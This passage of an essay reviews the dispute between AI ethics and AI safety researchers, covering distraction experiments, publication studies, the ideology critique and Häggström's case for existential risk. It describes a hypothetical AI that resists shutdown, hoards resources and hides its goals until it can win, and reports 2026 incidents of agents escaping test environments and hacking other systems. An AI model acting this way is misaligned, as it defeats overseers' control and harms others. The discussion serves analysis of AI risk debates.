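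The extinction headlines worked, in the sense that they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
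| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the 0.18 increase in concern is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 fits the distraction argument but narrowly misses significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). It did not recur in Study 3, but that study was not an exact repeat, because its participants were all American (half of Study 2's were British) and rated every statement rather than one of each kind. The article's title is therefore somewhat firmer than its results. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results more carefully, as no consistent evidence of distraction. Across the experiments, people remained more worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction.

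*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes herself was more cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is right, because the experiment leaves out the competition for limited attention and funding that the argument is about. The control group read nothing, but in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about bias. Participants could also give every problem a high score, while a research council has a limited budget to divide among them.

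*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while dangerous capabilities received 21.6%. So concern about catastrophe has not displaced all of the experts' other concerns, though a single survey can't show whether their priorities have shifted.

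Some evidence also suggests that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilise people for AI governance. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Two communities that seldom publish together

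If safety and ethics researchers worked together, money for one would often help the other. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,874 purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and only 609 (9.5%) that mixed the two. They also found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics.

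The 83.1% figure seems to leave out the 51% of researchers with at least two papers who are mixed, meaning that their work matches keywords from both fields. It follows exactly from the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if one excludes every collaboration with a mixed researcher, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller did so and that the figure describes only specialists. Among specialists the split is real, since random pairing would keep only about half of collaborations inside a camp.

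Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the co-authorship network itself.

The near-equal totals are weak evidence against the idea that safety research has displaced ethics research in academic publishing. They are not conclusive, because the sample includes the two main AI ethics conferences and excludes the preprints and company reports in which much safety work appears.

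In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the conflict as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found the expected split between present harms and future capabilities, but also that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend starting with these shared problems. Roytburg and Miller give the example of tools that safety researchers build to see inside a model, which could help an auditor find out why it discriminates.

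Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two academic conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered many of the safety papers from laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the money for safety research therefore does not come from a pool shared with ethics research. If OpenAI cut its alignment research, the savings probably would not go to sociologists studying its data workers.

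### Grants, agendas and laws

Public concern does not decide who gets grants, what companies' researchers work on, or which bills a committee considers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, lists funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention as questions still open after Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

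The little evidence about money comes from Grunewald's early study, and it doesn't suggest that funding for AI ethics collapsed. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after that spring's headlines about extinction, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years. But foundations plan grants well in advance, and a few awards can't show what ethics researchers would have received if extinction had never become news. Researchers would have to track funders' budgets and companies' staffing over several years to find out.

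The critics' case is strongest when it concerns meeting agendas. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider that normal for an international meeting, just as a climate summit focuses on global warming rather than air pollution. This is a reasonable defence of the summit, but time there was limited, and most of the roundtable time on risk went to subjects related to existential risk.

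A government institute also has a fixed budget. In 2024, the research organisation Data & Society and groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla wrote to the US commerce secretary about the new AI Safety Institute. In their letter, *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now*, they insisted that addressing theoretical risks begins with the ways AI is hurting people now.

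In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian Chen, Data & Society's policy director, agrees that AI should be safe but urges people who care about real-world harms to resist the slogan "AI safety". He fears that it will produce a "techno-bureaucracy" of audits and evaluations that leaves companies' demand for data unquestioned. Lindgren makes a similar complaint about "ethics" and "fairness". Häggström's argument that the pool of resources is growing does not address this worry, because even if concern about catastrophe doubled the money for work on present harms, all of it could go to testing hiring software rather than asking whether employers should use it.

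## Is AI safety an ideology, or is the danger real?

Critical scholars also say that talk of AI catastrophe is an ideology, a set of ideas that makes the power of AI companies look natural or inevitable. More funding wouldn't answer this charge. The experiments on distraction don't settle it either, because a newspaper reader can keep worrying about biased hiring and still come to believe that only OpenAI can protect her from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost everything).

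### Lindgren, Crawford, Benjamin and Zuboff on extinction

Lindgren has no well-known position on superintelligence, existential risk or alignment. The description of his *Critical Theory of AI* names surveillance, algorithmic control, and sexist and racist bias as the problems that persist. Any view of extinction has to be inferred from his theory, which gives grounds both for doubting the danger and for taking it seriously. His idea of an ideology behind AI raises the question of who gains from stories about superintelligence, and his insistence that technology is not an autonomous force is hard to reconcile with a machine escaping its owners' control. But he and Holmström also accepted Latour's point that a machine can change what people do in ways nobody planned, so he has no reason in principle to rule out losing control of one.

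In the conclusion of *Atlas of AI* (2021), Crawford describes what she and the historian Alex Campolo call enchanted determinism, in which people see AI as magical and beyond the known world, yet trust it to predict everyday life with certainty. Utopians expect computation to solve every problem, while dystopians fear a superintelligence that dominates or destroys humanity. Crawford calls the two outlooks "metaphysical twins" because both camps locate power in the technology itself and ignore the economic forces around it. She adds that dystopians rarely consider how many people extractive computing systems already dominate. Her description fits films about killer robots better than it fits safety researchers who attribute the danger to competition between companies, because those researchers are also making a claim about economic forces.

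In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, Benjamin (2024) attacks the motives of AI's "evangelists". She recalls giving a talk on racist algorithms in Princeton in 2016, where a mathematician politely assured her that more advanced AI would eventually show people how to deal with such problems. She accuses the evangelists of presenting themselves as humanity's saviours while planning a future for a small minority, and she connects their values with eugenics. She also writes that AI safety teams and principles are multiplying partly as a way to hoard power and resources.

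She repeated the argument in her Tanner Lectures at Harvard in 2025. If the evangelists persuade people that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is possible, imminent and dangerous, people may feel compelled to entrust their fate to the evangelists. The Nerd Reich's *'We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures'* quotes her as calling hype and doom "two sides of the same Bitcoin". According to Harvard Gazette's *Future doesn't have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin* (2025), she also said that billionaires who build bunkers against an AI apocalypse "are not reliable stewards of the collective good". All of this is compatible with thinking that superintelligence is possible.

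El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, draws on Zuboff's work when he calls existential risk an ideological distraction, but the conclusion is his own. Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* is about the danger of machines that serve their owners too well, which leaves open whether a machine could also escape its owners' control.

### How a warning can help the people it warns about

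According to the ideology argument, a company can benefit from saying its product might kill everyone, odd as that seems. If superintelligence is coming anyway, the public can't decide against it and can only hope that the right people build it first. The people building the systems are also the ones who understand the danger best, so governments turn to them for advice. The debate then shifts from whether to build the systems to the technical question of how to build them safely.

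Several critics describe parts of this process. The AI Now Institute, a research group that Crawford co-founded, says the promise that AGI will arrive soon is skewing many debates about AI's effects on society. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. Bareis and Ackerl think the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy and creating political lock-in. They cite a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as an example. The writer Jasmine Sun, who is closer to the industry, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that many people in AI believe somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does.

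In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that both the people racing to build AGI and the people warning about it come from the seven movements in the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to transform human beings through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres also connect the movements with eugenics. Häggström reports that Torres concludes even safety researchers who want a slowdown should not be trusted, because they would rejoin the race once they thought they had solved alignment.

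Häggström finds this uncharitable. He accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton's comparison of AI takeover with bias but leaving out Hinton's call to confront bias urgently. But he admits that Torres has a point about the industry, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a warning about extinction from AI and kept racing to develop it.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on intellectual ancestry. As an explainer by Globaia puts it, engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do, and a system meant to do everything has no specific job to be tested against. This is a good argument, and it is also a reason to worry about AI safety.

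Some critics have judged extinction talk by a test from Habermas, whose rule about consent Lindgren adopts. In Habermas's theory of communication, a speaker who wants real agreement claims that her statement is true, that she means it, and that it is right by shared norms. The critics find fault with extinction talk on all three counts.

They dispute its truth on philosophical grounds, arguing that intelligence belongs to a living person among other people, so nobody can produce it by copying what brain matter does. Even if that is the best way to use the word "intelligence", software that can break into a power station's computers is dangerous.

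The critics' argument about sincerity is stronger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned of existential risk while his company lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. The critics concede that some people who give such warnings believe them. On shared norms, they criticize longtermism for relying on guesses about the distant future. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public, because people don't need a theory about future generations to object to AI killing them and their families within a few years.

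### A useful belief can still be true

The obvious reply to the ideology argument is that a danger can be real even when people profit from fear of it, as smoke alarm makers do from fear of fire. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes this reply in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligence would end human life. The reviewer says the only question that matters is whether the book is correct. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda, but they could have one and still be right about the danger.

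Motives matter when the public has to take somebody's word. If a company says that a model it keeps secret is terrifyingly powerful, its interest in attracting investors is a good reason to doubt the claim. That interest is a much weaker reason to doubt an argument whose steps anyone can check.

AI safety could be an ideology even if the people predicting doom are sincere. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, thinks technology experts who invoke an AI apocalypse are usually "grifters", but he thinks even the sincere ones feed enthusiasm for AI. He writes that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve everything. That could hold even if the prediction were true, because a true belief can also give power to the wrong people. But a critic who calls AI safety an ideology in the sense of false consciousness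 has to show that the belief is false.

Häggström breaks the case for danger into premises that critics could dispute separately. The first is that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at the skills needed to seize control of the world. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence through a slow, crude search, and that it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible design. The second premise is that such a machine could come fairly soon. When he wrote in 2024, many estimates had fallen from decades to less than ten years, and he thought progress might become much faster once AI could do AI research.

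His last premise is that unless developers align the machine's goals closely with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. He supports this with two ideas that he credits to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. The paperclip machine would have a reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off, since it can't make paperclips once it is off. It may also have a reason to hide its goals until it is strong enough to win. It wouldn't need a robot body, since it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it.

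The argument is valid as a warning, because Häggström concludes only that people *risk* creating such a machine, without estimating how large the risk is. The premise about motives is the weakest. Even if most possible goals are dangerous, developers aren't necessarily likely to produce them. Developers train systems on human writing and correct them along the way, and whether that is enough to prevent dangerous goals is an empirical question. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction are "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. In the same article, Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20%.

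Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain which premise is wrong. He speculates that they may have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they now believe the subject is silly, or that people who see society as a conflict between the privileged and the marginalised may struggle with a threat that would kill everyone. This is the ideology argument used against the critics, and it has the same defect. He does at least give his reasons for thinking the danger is real first, and he labels the psychology as speculation.

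### Three manifestos and a middle position

Each side accuses the other of treating a contested future as settled. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the assumptions in one text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents the existential risk camp. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationism, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible with little regulation. The research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute, represents critical AI scholarship. The table summarizes Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading of the texts on four dimensions.

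| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Misaligned AI destroys humanity | Growth without limit | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Social order | Global coordination | Markets and entrepreneurs | Community leadership and shared resources |
| Science and technology | Progress escapes human control | Progress solves every material problem | Research is political, and not building can be right |
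| Determinism or agency | Catastrophe unless governments act | Prosperity if markets stay free | Deeper inequality unless people resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find all three camps deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They find this even in DAIR, which explicitly rejects determinism about technology.

Three texts are a tiny sample, and all of them are manifestos, written to persuade readers that everything depends on acting now. A peer-reviewed article by a safety researcher or a sociologist might have looked quite different. Oldenburg and Papyshev also set out to study how the groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", so their question partly assumed their finding. A conditional warning, such as "this bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it", is not deterministic. Likewise, MIRI's call for an international "off switch" makes sense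 only if people can still stop superintelligence.

For the same reason, the study doesn't quite support its contrast between MIRI and DAIR on refusal. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that refusing to build something is central only for DAIR, but MIRI wants the world to refuse to build superintelligence. Both organisations reject the idea that a company may build whatever it can, though they give very different reasons and DAIR's refusal covers far more of the technology now in use.

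Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend pragmatism, which means judging policies by observable results and adjusting them as evidence comes in. That would work well for hiring software, where an auditor can measure the results every month, but it works badly for a catastrophe that happens once.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a position between the camps. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, calls AGI and superintelligence hypothetical and says nobody should treat them as AI's inevitable future. It also wants debate to confront democratic questions and trade-offs that go beyond technology. This is a sensible starting point, because a hypothetical system may still be possible, and a government can prepare for it or forbid it without claiming that it will arrive.

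### What the events of 2026 changed

In their 2024 article on class and capitalism, Lindgren and his two colleagues referred to AI's "poor functioning". That has aged badly. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (A mathematician who had been working on the problem disputes the credit.)

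In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford explained a program's victories at the board game Go as "statistical analysis at scale", and pointed out that games are closed worlds with clear rules for winning. According to Ahmed (2026), in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, she described AI agents in nearly the same words in March 2026. The description may be accurate, but it doesn't show that such systems' abilities are limited. A proof that a computer can check is a little like a game, because it also has clear rules for success, so AI's results in mathematics alone would not refute her.

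Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents much less like a game, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission plans to investigate both companies, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December 2026. The incidents support the safety researchers on an important point, because developers did lose control of systems they were testing. They don't show that the agents wanted power or that a takeover is likely.

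This supports Crawford's politics more than her account of the technology. In the same March talk, months before the Commission's plans became news, she warned that agents could open "new attack surfaces". Ahmed reports that she also complained about accountability laundering, in which the designer, the company deploying a system and the customer each say someone else is responsible. She wants a chain of accountability that regulators can follow. An agent that breaks into another company's computers makes that demand more urgent, whether or not it is a step towards superintelligence.

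Some other critics' arguments depend on AI being weak. El Louadi's dismissal of extinction is harder to defend than it was in 2025, and so is the Habermasian claim that machine intelligence rests on a conceptual mistake. In a June interview with Salon (2026), Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of technology companies, said he wanted people to pop the AI bubble and salvage what they can. His interviewer said that his book tells readers to stop repeating that AI will someday be smarter than humans, partly because it is untrue. Investors may still lose their money, but that would not show that AI is weak, since railway investors lost theirs in the nineteenth century even though the trains ran.

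*Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* avoids the problem by arguing that the political danger lies more in what AI can do, including helping people with fascist aims, than in any failure to perform as promised. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* also distances itself from "AI debunkers", who think the technology amounts to nothing. The arguments about ownership, labour and surveillance hold even if AI succeeds. An employer who wants to replace or watch staff can do more of both with software that works, and a company whose agents solve famous problems has more power than one whose chatbot makes things up.

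Company leaders are now proposing limits on their own work, and this is the hardest evidence to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation for their own benefit.

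Sacks sounds much like Benjamin here, but people who think the danger is a pretext could want opposite remedies: dropping the rules, or taking them out of the companies' hands. Amodei's plan is hard to explain if the warnings are only marketing, because a government that can block training can cost Anthropic a great deal of money. But he opposes a general pause, so the plan assumes that the companies will keep building more powerful systems.

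The argument about guardians looks stronger still in the dispute over how to measure AI progress. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that companies could easily game this measure. He may well be right, but two AI companies were arguing over how the rest of the world should measure them.

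### Rules that both camps could support

Häggström describes three ways AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism can line up two against one. In a 2023 public debate, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Torres puts safety researchers and accelerationists on the same side. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". A company that can't stop its chatbot from producing racist slurs also has reason to worry about a more capable system.

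Outside audits are the most practical place to start. They would support Crawford's chain of accountability, and Amodei also wants outside testing. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The same auditor could check whether an agent can leave its test environment and whether a model treats women's CVs worse than men's.

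The camps would still disagree about what should happen next. A safety researcher might be satisfied if the company fixed the fault and passed a second test. DAIR holds that the people living with the system should also be able to reject it after it passes. Neither the second test nor the right to reject the system is much use if the company chooses the auditor, writes the test and keeps the results.
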